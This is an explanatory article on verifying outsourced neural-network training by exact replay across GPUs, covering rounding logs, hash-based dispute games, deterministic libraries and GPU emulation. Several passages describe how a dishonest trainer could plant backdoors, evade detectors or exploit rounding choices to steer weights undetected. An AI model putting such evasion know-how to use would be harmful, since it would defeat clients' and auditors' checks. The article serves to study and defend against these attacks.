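# Optimistic verifiable training: checking a training run by repeating it on different GPUs

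## The audit protocol, and why different GPUs break it

Optimistic verifiable training is a method for checking that a company trained a neural network as promised. An independent party repeats the training on its own machines and compares the result with the model the company delivered. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to make this work between different types of GPU, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Without its method, two honest runs on different GPUs produce different models, so comparing them reveals very little about whether the company kept its promise.

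A neural network can be treated as a long list of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and changes the weights so that the network does slightly better on them. The final weights depend on the data, the order of the batches, the program's settings and the random numbers it uses. Anyone who has all of these can repeat the training and would expect to get the same weights.

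The three Stanford researchers had in mind an education start-up that wants to adapt Llama-70b, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to its own teaching material. The start-up lacks the hardware, so it pays a training service. The service could add data that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger), or stop early and bill for the full run. When the start-up later notices that the model behaves oddly, it needs a way to hold the service to account.

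Inspecting the finished model may not help much. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that a model with a backdoor can score normally on benchmarks. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker could defeat Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector, just by taking smaller training steps on the poisoned data. Researchers are therefore interested in checking how the trainer made the model.

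The protocol has four parties. The *client* orders the model and supplies the data and instructions. The *trainer* trains the model. The *auditor* is a third party whom the client trusts, perhaps a non-profit organisation or a rival training service, with enough computing power to repeat the run. The *judge* settles any dispute between trainer and auditor but can do very little computing, at most about one pass through the training data.

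"Optimistic" means that everybody accepts the work unless someone challenges it. The term comes from blockchain engineering, where "optimistic rollups" handle large computations on a similar principle. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes a result final if nobody objects within a fixed period, while Su and colleagues also accept results by default but add random spot checks. In the Stanford scheme, the client's suspicion sets off the audit, so the auditor does no work until there is a dispute, though the trainer has to keep records of every run in case one arises.

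### The verification game

Auditors can be wrong or corrupt, so an auditor who accuses the trainer has to show where in training the trainer went astray. The Stanford group adapted a procedure for this from *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), which aimed to run large computations for Ethereum, a blockchain whose own network can reliably check only tiny ones. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the essential idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. If two parties start a computation from the same state and finish in different states, there must be a first step where their results differ, and a referee only has to find that step and check it.

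To make the search efficient, the trainer and auditor use fingerprints of the model's weights. At regular intervals, each takes a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, and computes its SHA-256 *hash*. The hash is 32 bytes long however large the model is, and changing a single bit of the weights gives a completely different hash. Each party then builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing the checkpoint hashes together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value, the *root*, remains. Altering any checkpoint changes the root, so a trainer who hands over the root has committed to every checkpoint in the run.

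Once challenged, the trainer must share the settings, the model's architecture, the randomness and the checkpointing interval, along with a record of rounding choices that the next section explains. The auditor repeats the training from the beginning, builds a second tree and compares the roots. If the roots match, the auditor clears the trainer. The last leaf should also match the model the client received, since otherwise the audit has checked a different model. If the roots differ, the next step is to search for the point where the two runs diverged.

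In one of the Stanford experiments, the researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on 50,000 images in batches of 64, going through the whole set 100 times. This took 50,000 × 100 / 64, or about 78,125 steps. Hashing a checkpoint every 5 steps, the interval they used when timing the method, gives a tree with 15,625 leaves. Trainer and auditor first compare the two hashes just below the root, one for each half of the run. If the hashes for the earlier half differ, the first disagreement is in that half. If they match, every checkpoint in that half matches too, and the disagreement is in the later half. They then split the half containing the first disagreement in the same way. Each round halves the number of checkpoints left to search, so after about 14 rounds (2^14 is 16,384) they find a checkpoint they agree on followed by one they don't, and only the five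 steps between the two remain in dispute.

To repeat those five steps, the judge needs the starting weights, which cannot be recovered from the hashes in the tree. Srivastava and colleagues do not say who should supply them. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's game, the party under challenge does. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde*, whose protocol descends from the same idea, that a referee could take the starting checkpoint from either side. The choice does not affect security, because both sides have already agreed on the checkpoint's hash. The judge hashes the file to check that it is the right checkpoint, runs the five steps, and sees whose next hash matches the result.

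Many training recipes maintain running averages of past updates, called the *optimizer state*, which are needed to resume a run properly. The 2024 algorithm hashes only the weights, so with such a recipe a party could in principle give the judge genuine weights and false averages. Arun and colleagues prevent this by including the optimizer state in the checkpoint.

They also refined the search to reduce hashing, which took around 15 seconds per checkpoint on an ordinary processor for an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimizer state. Their trainers record only a few checkpoints at first, then rerun the disputed stretch and record more closely spaced ones inside it. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the reruns add up to less than 6% of the original training. Once a single step is in dispute, the parties compare hashes within it until they narrow the dispute to one operation, such as a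 matrix multiplication, and the referee computes only that operation.

The game needs the trainer's cooperation, and a dishonest trainer might stall. A trainer who fails to reveal a requested hash within the time limit therefore fails the audit. The judge can also penalise the auditor for a false alarm.

The scheme relies on a *1-of-n honesty assumption*, meaning that at least one of n auditors is honest. An honest auditor will detect any attack that changes the weights, but if every auditor is dishonest, the protocol gives no protection. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought even one honest, unpaid checker was too much to expect in a large anonymous network. They proposed large rewards for finding errors, and had the system force a deliberate error about once in a thousand tasks so that checkers would have something to find. A client who picks and pays a known auditor is more likely to get an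 honest check, but still has to find someone willing to repeat the entire run.

### Why honest parties get different weights

The protocol as described so far assumes that two honest runs agree to the last bit, but runs on different types of GPU do not. Their roots would differ every time, and the search would find a first disagreement between two parties who had both trained correctly. A judge with a third type of GPU might well match neither of them.

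The trouble starts with how computers store fractions. A floating-point number has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a mantissa m, and for ordinary values it stands for

(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.m

where the bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. The mantissa sets the precision. The common 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 5 and 10, and cannot represent anything larger than 65,504. FP64 has 11 and 52. After each operation the computer rounds the result to a number that the format can represent, and this makes the order of additions matter.

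*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16 where 65504 − 65504 + 1 has two different answers depending on the order of addition, even though both orders follow the standard's rules of arithmetic. Working from left to right gives 0 + 1 = 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first should give −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds to −65504, and adding 65504 then gives 0.

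Training involves a great many such sums, and different types of GPU add them up in different orders. A GPU divides each operation among thousands of threads that run in parallel. How it does so depends on the number and size of its computing units. Of the three types in the Stanford tests, the Titan XP has 3,840 cores, the RTX 2080 Ti has 4,352 and the A40 has 10,752. Cache sizes and memory access times also differ between types, which changes when each group of threads runs and therefore the order in which partial sums are added.

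The circuits themselves can also differ. Badash and colleagues report a multiplication of two four-number vectors for which NVIDIA's L40S returns 0 and its A100 returns 0.0020. (They also found that the L40S's chip family accumulates sums in the same structure as the A100's, so it is not clear what produces the gap in this example.)

Srivastava and colleagues also found a difference between GPUs that rounding doesn't cause. Some networks use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. With the same seed, the random number generator in PyTorch, the software they used, produced identical lists on every GPU they tried, up to a length of 40,960. At 40,961 numbers, an older GPU produced a different list. They avoided this problem by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

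*Repeatability* means that the same machine gives the same answer each time. An audit needs *bitwise reproducibility*, which here means that different machines give the same answer down to the last bit. Repeatability is not automatic, since threads may finish in a different order from one run to the next, but software settings can usually secure it. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes the documentation for the company's linear algebra library. NVIDIA promises that a given version of the library returns the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors. It does not promise this across versions, and it warns that the same function with the same inputs may not give bit-identical results on a different architecture.

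In the Stanford experiments, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical models. Runs on different types gave models with similar overall accuracy but different weights, and often different predictions on individual inputs, even though the runs used the same software version and seed and had every deterministic setting switched on.

The auditor could buy the same GPU model as the trainer, but that would shrink the pool of possible auditors and rule out most cases in which one service checks a rival. Alternatively, every machine could add numbers in the same fixed order. NVIDIA describes a summation routine that does this, and its result does not depend on the GPU's architecture. But every operation in training would need a fixed order, which tends to slow training down.

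### Why not allow a small difference?

Honest runs drift apart only gradually, so a verifier could accept small differences between them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds a protocol on this idea. The trainer records the data in each batch and saves the weights every k steps, which takes much more storage than saving hashes. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, runs k steps and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. That stretch of k steps passes if the distance is at most a tolerance δ. To save work, the verifier checks only the stretches in which the weights moved furthest.

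Jia and colleagues measured how fast honest replays drift from the original run, expressing the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently by different parties. The error was about 0.001 when they replayed a small image classifier's training one step at a time, and about 0.97 when they replayed the whole run, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the full-run error only to 0.58, and they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The researchers concluded that reproducing an entire run was "impossible" and that a verifier should compare only short stretches.

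The margin δ has to exceed the largest honest drift, and Jia and colleagues asked that it also stay below the distance between two independently trained models. That upper limit guards against models that happen to be similar, but a cheat can deliberately construct checkpoints that fall within the margin. Jia and colleagues also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training, but this did not hold up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Congyu Fang and all seven people who wrote the original paper, reported that such records can be forged, and other groups reached similar conclusions.

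Some tolerances may still work. Yao and colleagues set separate error limits for each operation in the network. Su and colleagues compare gradients, the proposed changes to the weights at each step, because differences show up more clearly there than in the weights themselves. In their tests, an attacker who knew the rules got past proof-of-learning, even when it compared weights after every step, but never got past their gradient check. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues have several cloud providers repeat parts of a run and look for the one whose results differ. Their method correctly identified 99.6% of malicious providers in their own tests, but the attack used by Su and colleagues defeated it in at least one setting. A tolerance that has survived every attack so far may be good enough for many clients, but it doesn't guarantee that the run was done correctly. Su and colleagues say they aim to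 catch only deviations that show up in the gradients.

Exact comparison gives a cheating trainer no tolerance to exploit. It also lets the parties exchange short hashes, whereas comparison within a tolerance requires the weights themselves. Jia and colleagues' finding that whole runs cannot be reproduced assumes that hardware and its low-level software add a little random noise at every step. If the trainer and auditor can remove that noise during training, it won't accumulate, and the finding doesn't rule out exact comparison.

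## How the rounding log keeps two GPUs in step

The differences between two honest runs begin in the last few bits of each result. Srivastava and colleagues stop them from spreading by having the trainer and auditor calculate more precisely than the client needs and then round the extra bits away. For a model in FP32, they compute in FP64, whose mantissa is 29 bits longer. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are therefore 2^29, or about 537 million, FP64 steps apart. If the results from two GPUs differ by a few dozen FP64 steps, they will nearly always round to the same FP32 number.

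A neural network is made of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In the *forward pass*, a batch of examples goes through the layers to produce predictions. In the *backward pass*, the computer works back from the errors in those predictions to find how each weight should change. The trainer rounds the output of every layer in both passes so that small numerical errors don't build up from layer to layer. The rounding function, *rnd*, takes a number b that sets how coarsely it rounds. At b = 32, it gives the nearest FP32 number. Lowering b by one drops a bit and doubles the gap between neighbouring results, so at b = 26 the gap is 64 times as wide as at b = 32.

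Rounding alone fails when a value falls close to a *rounding boundary*, the midpoint between two representable numbers. Suppose only whole numbers are representable. If the trainer's GPU produces 2.4999 and the auditor's produces 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor rounds to 3. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0002 to 1, and the two GPUs start the next layer with different inputs.

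The trainer therefore keeps a *rounding log*, with one entry for each rounded value. The function *log* compares the value with its rounded version and writes 0 for "down" or 2 for "up". During an audit, the auditor repeats the computation, reads the entry and applies the function *rev*, which reverses the auditor's rounding if its direction differs from the logged one. In the example, the trainer has logged "down", so the auditor rounds 2.5001 down to 2 instead of up to 3 and gets the same result as the trainer.

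The auditor would introduce new errors if it copied every rounding direction in the log. If the trainer has 2.01 and the auditor has 1.99, both values round to 2 without any correction. But the trainer rounded down, and if the auditor also rounds down, it gets 1. To prevent this, the trainer logs "ignore" (coded as 1) whenever a value is within a threshold τ of the number it rounds to. With τ = 0.25, the trainer logs "ignore" for 2.01, and the auditor rounds 1.99 to 2 as usual. The value 2.4999 is 0.4999 away from 2, so the trainer still logs "down".

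### Exact replication in the tests

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on two models. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 90.7% accuracy. They also further trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Shakespeare. They tested each model with every pairing of trainer and auditor GPUs among the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti.

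With ordinary FP32 training, the weights on different GPUs increasingly diverged. Computing in FP64 and rounding to FP32 did not prevent this without corrections by the auditor. When the auditor followed the log, the weights stayed identical throughout the run, for both models and every pair of GPUs.

The auditor needed very few corrections to achieve this. The average numbers per training step for ResNet-50 were:

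| Rounding amount b | 32 | 31 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward pass | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-2 needed about 21 corrections per step at b = 32 and none at b = 27. At one byte per entry, the log for a single step takes 456 MB for ResNet-50 and 92 MB for GPT-2, so it has about 456 million and 92 million entries. The auditor therefore corrected about one value in 18 million for ResNet-50 (0.0000055%) and one in 4.4 million for GPT-2 (0.000023%). The paper prints lower percentages, 0.000002% and 0.000009%, which do not match its own tables. A couple of dozen mismatches per step were enough to make uncorrected runs diverge.

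Coarser rounding reduces mismatches because it leaves fewer rounding boundaries that could fall between the two GPUs' values. Rounding at b = 26 did not change the accuracy of either model. For these two tasks, coarse rounding might have kept the GPUs in step without a log, although an average of zero mismatches per step doesn't rule out an occasional mismatch in a long run.

The log can correct only differences in rounding. It can't fix the mismatch in PyTorch's long lists of random numbers, which also affected the RTX 2080 Ti in lists of 69,633 numbers or more. GPT-2 uses dropout, so the trainer and auditor would have dropped different values, and rounding could not have removed that difference. Generating the lists in shorter pieces works only if both parties do so from the start. They could also take their random numbers from an outside source. Sharing a seed was enough to match the order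 of the batches and the starting weights.

### How large a difference the log can repair

The method depends on the divergence d, the difference between two GPUs' results for the same operation on the same input. Srivastava and colleagues require d to be smaller than both the rounding step (the gap between neighbouring rounded numbers) and 2τ.

These conditions are not enough under the printed procedure. For example, with a step of 1 and τ = 0.25, a trainer value of 2.26 and an auditor value of 1.90 differ by 0.36, which is below both 1 and 0.5. The trainer rounds to 2 and logs "down", because 2.26 is more than 0.25 away from 2. The auditor would have rounded 1.90 up to 2, but the logged "down" makes rev return 1. This counterexample is not in the paper, but it follows from the printed pseudocode, as do the stricter limits below. The released code may treat such values differently.

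The difference d must not exceed τ, because the auditor's value can be any distance from 2 on the other side. A limit of 2τ would be right if that value also had to be at least τ away from 2. Values that the trainer marks "ignore" also limit d to half a step minus τ, because such a value can lie as far as τ from its rounded result. If the auditor's value differs by more than that, it may cross the rounding boundary with no log entry to correct it. A τ of a quarter of a step makes the smaller of these two limits as large as possible, and the log can then repair any difference smaller than a quarter of a step.

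The researchers assume that two GPUs never differ by more than a quarter of an FP32 step on any operation. If so, τ = 0.25 is safe and the case of 2.26 and 1.90 cannot arise. But they prefer a larger τ where possible because a log with more "ignore" entries compresses better, though a larger τ leaves less room before the boundary.

They choose τ separately for each kind of layer. They run the layer on random inputs on pairs of different GPUs and collect the cases where the two results round to different numbers. They then use a binary search to find the largest τ at which the trainer would still have logged a direction in all of these cases. At b = 32, τ was 0.305 of an FP32 step for a convolution, the layer that does most of the computation in an image classifier. It was 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for two kinds of normalization layer, which only rescale their inputs.

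The figure for convolution implies that some differences between the two GPUs were large, about a fifth of a step or more. A value 0.305 steps from its rounded result is 0.195 steps from the boundary. It could set the threshold only if the other GPU's result was on the far side of that boundary.

Differences of that size must be rare. If values are spread evenly between representable numbers, the chance that a boundary separates two results equals the distance between them, measured in steps. One correction in 18 million therefore suggests an average difference well below a millionth of a step. The exceptions probably arise when large numbers almost cancel. The small remainder keeps the rounding error of the large numbers, while the FP32 numbers near it are very close together.

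The gap in the published conditions makes no practical difference for nearly all values, but the rare large differences in convolutions leave little margin. With τ = 0.305, a trainer at 2.30 would log "ignore" and an auditor at 2.51 would round to 3, even though they differ by only 0.21, within the assumed quarter of a step. The search for τ should catch most such cases, but it can't rule them out for inputs that weren't tested. It also can't detect wrongly copied directions when both values round to the same number, because it collects only pairs that round to different numbers. It would miss 2.26 and 1.90, for example, since both round to 2.

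The exact matches in the tests are good evidence that such failures are very rare for these models and GPUs. But in a much longer run, a single failure could leave an honest trainer and an honest auditor with different weights, and the judge would have to rule against one of them.

### A trainer who chooses the roundings

A dishonest trainer could choose the roundings instead of just recording them, because the auditor will copy whatever is in the log. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows in advance which type of GPU the auditor will use. This trainer can work out where the auditor's values will fall close to a rounding boundary, and can round either way at each of those places. With n such places, up to 2^n models would pass the audit, and the trainer can deliver whichever one behaves as the trainer wants. At 25 ambiguous roundings per step, n would reach about 2 million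 over the full ResNet-50 run. Nobody could try every combination, but a trainer might find a useful one with a smarter search.

The printed pseudocode gives a dishonest trainer even more freedom. The auditor checks whether the logged direction differs from its own, but not whether its own value is near a rounding boundary. If the trainer falsely logs "down" for a value of 2.9, the auditor will replace 3 with 2. A trainer could therefore choose between two neighbouring numbers for almost any of the 456 million values in a step, without knowing which GPU the auditor uses.

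An auditor could guard against this by refusing to correct values too far from a boundary, but the cut-off must allow for the largest difference an honest trainer could produce. If the auditor accepts corrections up to a quarter of a step on either side of each boundary, half of all values remain open to manipulation. A much tighter cut-off would protect most of those values, but it might reject an honest trainer over one of the rare large differences. A training step that needed thousands of corrections instead of about 25 would also be suspicious.

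Srivastava and colleagues reply that the models a trainer could reach are probably very similar. They found a distance of 1.1 between the weights of models trained on different GPUs, compared with 133.2 between models trained on the same data in different orders. This makes a dramatic attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. The distance of 1.1 comes from unchosen errors that partly cancel out, whereas a trainer could choose errors that all push in the same direction. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. A backdoor might need only a small change in the right weights, while two models trained on differently ordered data may both be good despite the large distance between them.

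The larger figure also suggests that trainers could cheat more easily by choosing the random seed, which determines the order of the data. They could train several models honestly, deliver the one they like best and pass the audit. The client should therefore fix the seed before training begins.

Later research confirms that deliberately chosen errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 products and checks whether the total is above or below a dividing line. For an input exactly on the line, the totals from 1,000 ordinary runs stayed within about 0.9 billionths of the correct value. When the researchers deliberately tried different orders of addition, the error reached 3 billionths. They could also influence the order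 by running a second program on the same GPU, which pushed inputs near the line to the side they wanted at least 82.7% of the time, though inputs far enough from the line could not be pushed across it.

An attacker who can also alter the model has more options. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how such an attacker can make a model classify a chosen input differently on different hardware. The attacker moves the model's decision boundary close to that input, then amplifies the tiny numerical differences between devices until they change the classification. It is unclear whether a trainer who controls only the roundings could prepare a model this way.

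There is also evidence that small errors are hard to exploit. Yao and colleagues tried to change the answers of trained models by adding carefully chosen errors to their intermediate results. They never succeeded when the errors had to stay within limits based on measured differences between GPUs, even after they tripled those limits. Attacks sometimes succeeded under looser limits, based on the largest rounding errors theoretically possible. With the loosest of these, attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded 58.6% of the time for the easiest targets.

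The trainer is allowed a change of only a single FP32 step, so these results suggest that a trainer could do little in one pass through a network. But the trainer has the same opportunity tens of thousands of times during training, and a change in an early training step affects every later one. None of these experiments manipulated a rounding log during training, so it is still unknown whether a trainer could plant a useful backdoor that way.

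Giving the trainer no choice would be safer. Badash, Srivastava, Boneh and colleagues warn that a malicious provider might exploit differences between GPUs to make harmful changes that are hard to notice. One way to remove the choice is to make every GPU add numbers in the same order, as the company Gensyn does with its RepOps library. Another is for the auditor to work out exactly what the trainer's GPU should have produced. Badash and colleagues built a simulator that does this on an ordinary processor, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the trainer used. The simulator matched the GPU's results bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but they have not yet built it into a complete model.

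Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, has done this for running a complete model, but not for training one. Cankaya is concerned that a party to an agreement on AI could use unverifiable rounding to hide messages or unreported computation. The software predicts every rounding as a language model with 4 billion parameters processes its input on any of several types of NVIDIA GPU. The verifier has to know the hardware, the software versions and how many inputs the GPU processed together. Each value then has only one correct result, so a dishonest party can't choose how to round it.

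## What exact replay costs, in 2024 and since

The rounding log takes far more space than anything else a trainer keeps for an audit. For the ResNet-50 run, the log uses one byte per entry and grows by 456 MB at every training step, while the hashes of all the checkpoints take up half a megabyte.

Srivastava and colleagues shrink the log by packing five entries into each byte. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, and a byte has 256 possible values. This should save 80%, but they report 77%, which leaves 105 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2. Zip compression reduces these to 96 MB and 20 MB. Rounding more coarsely, at b = 26, saves only a little more.

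The ResNet-50 log comes to about 7.5 TB over 78,125 steps, while the model's weights take up 92 MB. The GPT-2 run was much shorter, with about 2,150 steps to process 1.1 million tokens at 8 sequences of 64 tokens per step. Its log comes to 43 GB.

The paper gives an upper bound for the size of the whole log:

|D| × E × B × (the layers' output sizes, summed over both passes)

Here |D| is the number of training examples, E the number of passes through them and B the batch size. The formula seems to have an extra factor of B. Training takes |D| × E / B steps, and each step logs the outputs for B examples, so B should cancel. For ResNet-50, the printed bound is 64 times too high.

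With the correction, the size of the log depends on how much data the model trains on, regardless of batch size. GPT-2's log works out to about 39 KB per token. At that rate, a run of 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes, and a larger model has more outputs to log for each token.

Srivastava and colleagues also say their log is over 140 times smaller than the records proof-of-learning would need for GPT-2. They assume that proof-of-learning stores 2.78 GB at every step. GPT-2's 117 million weights take only 0.47 GB in FP32, so the 2.78 GB probably includes FP64 weights and two sets of optimizer averages. The log is about 23 times smaller than the FP32 weights alone. For ResNet-50, the log is about the same size as the weights, so it saves no space.

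The comparison also depends on GPT-2's tiny batches. The log for a step grows with the batch size, while a checkpoint stays the same size. Above about 71,000 tokens per batch, GPT-2's log would exceed even 2.78 GB per step, and large language models often train on batches of millions of tokens. A trainer using proof-of-learning can also save checkpoints less often, though that makes cheating easier.

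The slowdown is harder to judge because the prototype code had not been optimised. A ResNet-50 step took the trainer 28 seconds and the auditor 31, compared with 24 seconds without rounding or logging. A GPT-2 step took them 11 and 13.5 seconds, compared with 8. The trainer therefore took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

It isn't clear whether the baseline ran in FP64. Its label, "No Rounding or Disk I/O", lists no other differences, which suggests that it did. The time also suggests this, because 24 seconds is very long for a batch of 64 small photographs. If so, the reported slowdown leaves out the effect of using FP64, which may be the largest source of delay. GPUs like these are much slower in FP64 than in FP32, and most clients would otherwise train in FP32 or lower precision. The researchers do list the delay from higher precision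 as a limitation. They suggest that a trainer could instead compute in FP32 and round to FP16, but they did not test this.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. With such a proof, the client would not need a trusted auditor, and the trainer could keep its weights secret. In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for most training. Srivastava and colleagues compared their rounding log method with a proof system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues. The proof system took 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and a batch size of 16. The rounding log method took 6 seconds per step for VGG-11 with the same batch size. Storage was similar, at 1.36 MB for the proof and 1.2 MB per step for the log.

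In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposed a way to avoid most of this overhead. Earlier systems translate training into whole-number arithmetic, which makes it a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed, and then prove all of it. The new design would check a random sample of the GPU's actual floating-point results.

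Before training, the trainer would publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training it would hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A separate device would hash the traffic between machines, which would make it harder to fabricate a run. The auditor would then pick steps and values at random. The trainer would rerun those steps on its own GPUs and prove that the chosen values match the hashes and follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

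If 1% of the entries in a matrix product were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss all the errors with a probability of 10^−20. But the same check would miss them about 63% of the time if only 0.01% of the entries were wrong, so a small, targeted change might well go undetected.

The trainer's reruns must match its original run exactly, though only on the same type of hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that ensuring an exact match slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2%. They estimate a total slowdown of about 2 to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, assuming faster hashing than their prototype achieved. The estimate does not cover runs that also split individual layers across several GPUs, for which the existing deterministic settings reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%.

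The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. The riskiest missing piece is a proof of the backward pass for a network with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. (Earlier systems have proved backward passes in whole-number arithmetic, so they presumably mean one that checks real floating-point results.)

With trusted hardware, the GPU would run the training in a protected environment and sign a statement of what it ran. Srivastava and colleagues object that this slows training and that extracting the signing key from a single GPU would destroy the guarantee for every client.

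### Fixing the order of operations

If every device performs the same operations in the same order, the auditor needs no rounding log. Gensyn's RepOps library, which Arun and colleagues used for Verde in 2025, enforces this on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs.

Besides fixing the order of additions, RepOps makes every chip round twice when calculating a × b + c, once after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some chips would otherwise do the calculation in one operation and round only once. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps makes the other devices do the same. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, which avoids the mismatches that Srivastava and colleagues found in long lists.

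In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps and about 28 days of computing on 48 H100s. Srivastava and colleagues had left distributed training to future work, but an auditor can replay any step of this 48-GPU run on one device.

To make this possible, the Gensyn team also had to specify how the GPUs share their work. The seed and the data files determine a single sequence of text segments, regardless of the number of GPUs. With 48 GPUs, each takes every 48th segment. The GPUs then add up their gradients in a fixed order, first within each machine of eight GPUs and then across the six machines. An auditor with one device does the work of each GPU in turn, adds the gradients in the same order, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one.

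At the speed the team measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and about 2.4 years to check the whole run. The team therefore wants many auditors to check different steps. They published checkpoints every 100 steps, so an auditor checking a step in between may first have to replay up to 99 others, which could take a day.

The weights and optimizer averages take about 16 GB per checkpoint, so roughly 810 checkpoints need about 13 TB of storage. A rounding log for the same number of tokens would need more than a thousand times as much.

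Making a run exactly repeatable slows training. Without hashing, RepOps was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed partly because the slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch more than RepOps, so a better network might widen it again. The real run also hashed the model's state at every step, which made it about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing delay by hashing on the GPUs.

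These comparisons also mix number formats, since PyTorch used BF16, a common 16-bit format, while RepOps did most of its multiplications with 8-bit integers. Sums of integers need no rounding, so their order doesn't matter and the GPU can use its fast matrix circuits. When both used BF16, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The model trained with integers predicted text slightly less well than a BF16 version trained on the same data. Gensyn's method has produced the largest exactly replayable run described here, but few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown unless they had to.

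### Reproducing the GPU's arithmetic

If the auditor emulates the trainer's GPU, the trainer can work at full speed, but the auditor has the harder job. NVIDIA does not fully document its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices. To build their simulator, Badash and colleagues fed these circuits carefully chosen numbers and inferred their behavior from the outputs.

To find the order of addition, they gave one group of products very large values that cancel out and all the others tiny values. If the chip adds up the group on its own, the large values cancel without affecting anything else. If it adds a tiny value before they have cancelled, rounding discards the tiny value and the total changes. They tried every possible group and found that the A100's generation adds the running total and the first eight products together, then adds the other eight. The H100's generation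 adds the running total and all sixteen products together.

The team also measured the precision of the sums by adding 1, −1 and a third number, and shrinking the third number until it disappeared from the result. The A100's generation keeps 24 bits and the H100's keeps 25. Both cut off any further bits instead of rounding to the nearest number. Other tests covered extremely small numbers and overflow. The simulator built from these findings works for three generations of NVIDIA chips and for 16-bit and 8-bit formats, though the team did not test every combination.

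The auditor's simulator is very slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, it took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An H100 running at its peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds, so the simulator is over 300,000 times slower. The matrix multiplications in one typical Open-1B step would take this processor about five months.

Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can accept slow replay because it has to happen only once. That is reasonable for a single operation, but not for a whole training run. Their simulator would fit better into a dispute procedure like Verde, where the parties first narrow their disagreement to one matrix multiplication, which a referee could settle in under a minute. The team also suggests a faster GPU version but has not yet built it.

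The simulator does not cover attention (the operation that lets a language model relate words to each other), convolutions, distributed training or chips from other manufacturers. The tests used GPU code the researchers wrote themselves. Commercial software may split a large multiplication into blocks in a different order, which the auditor would also have to reproduce. Cankaya's work on running a complete language model suggests this is possible.

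### Checking a sample

An auditor who accepts some risk of missing a cheat can avoid repeating the whole run. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program on the trainer's own computers records every training step and immediately reruns a random 1% of them. To record the steps quickly, the program combines each layer's weights into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. It also hashes the data and the optimizer state. The verifier reads the resulting certificate and doesn't have to train anything.

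Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The researchers measured this over 100 million tokens, a short run for a model of that size.

If the program reruns 1% of steps, a trainer who alters one step has a 99% chance of avoiding the rerun. With 100 altered steps the chance falls to 37%, and with 460 to about 1%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the trainer alters as much data as earlier research found was enough to poison a model. But they spread the alterations evenly over the run. A trainer who packed them into a few steps would have a better chance of escaping detection, although the poisoning might work less well.

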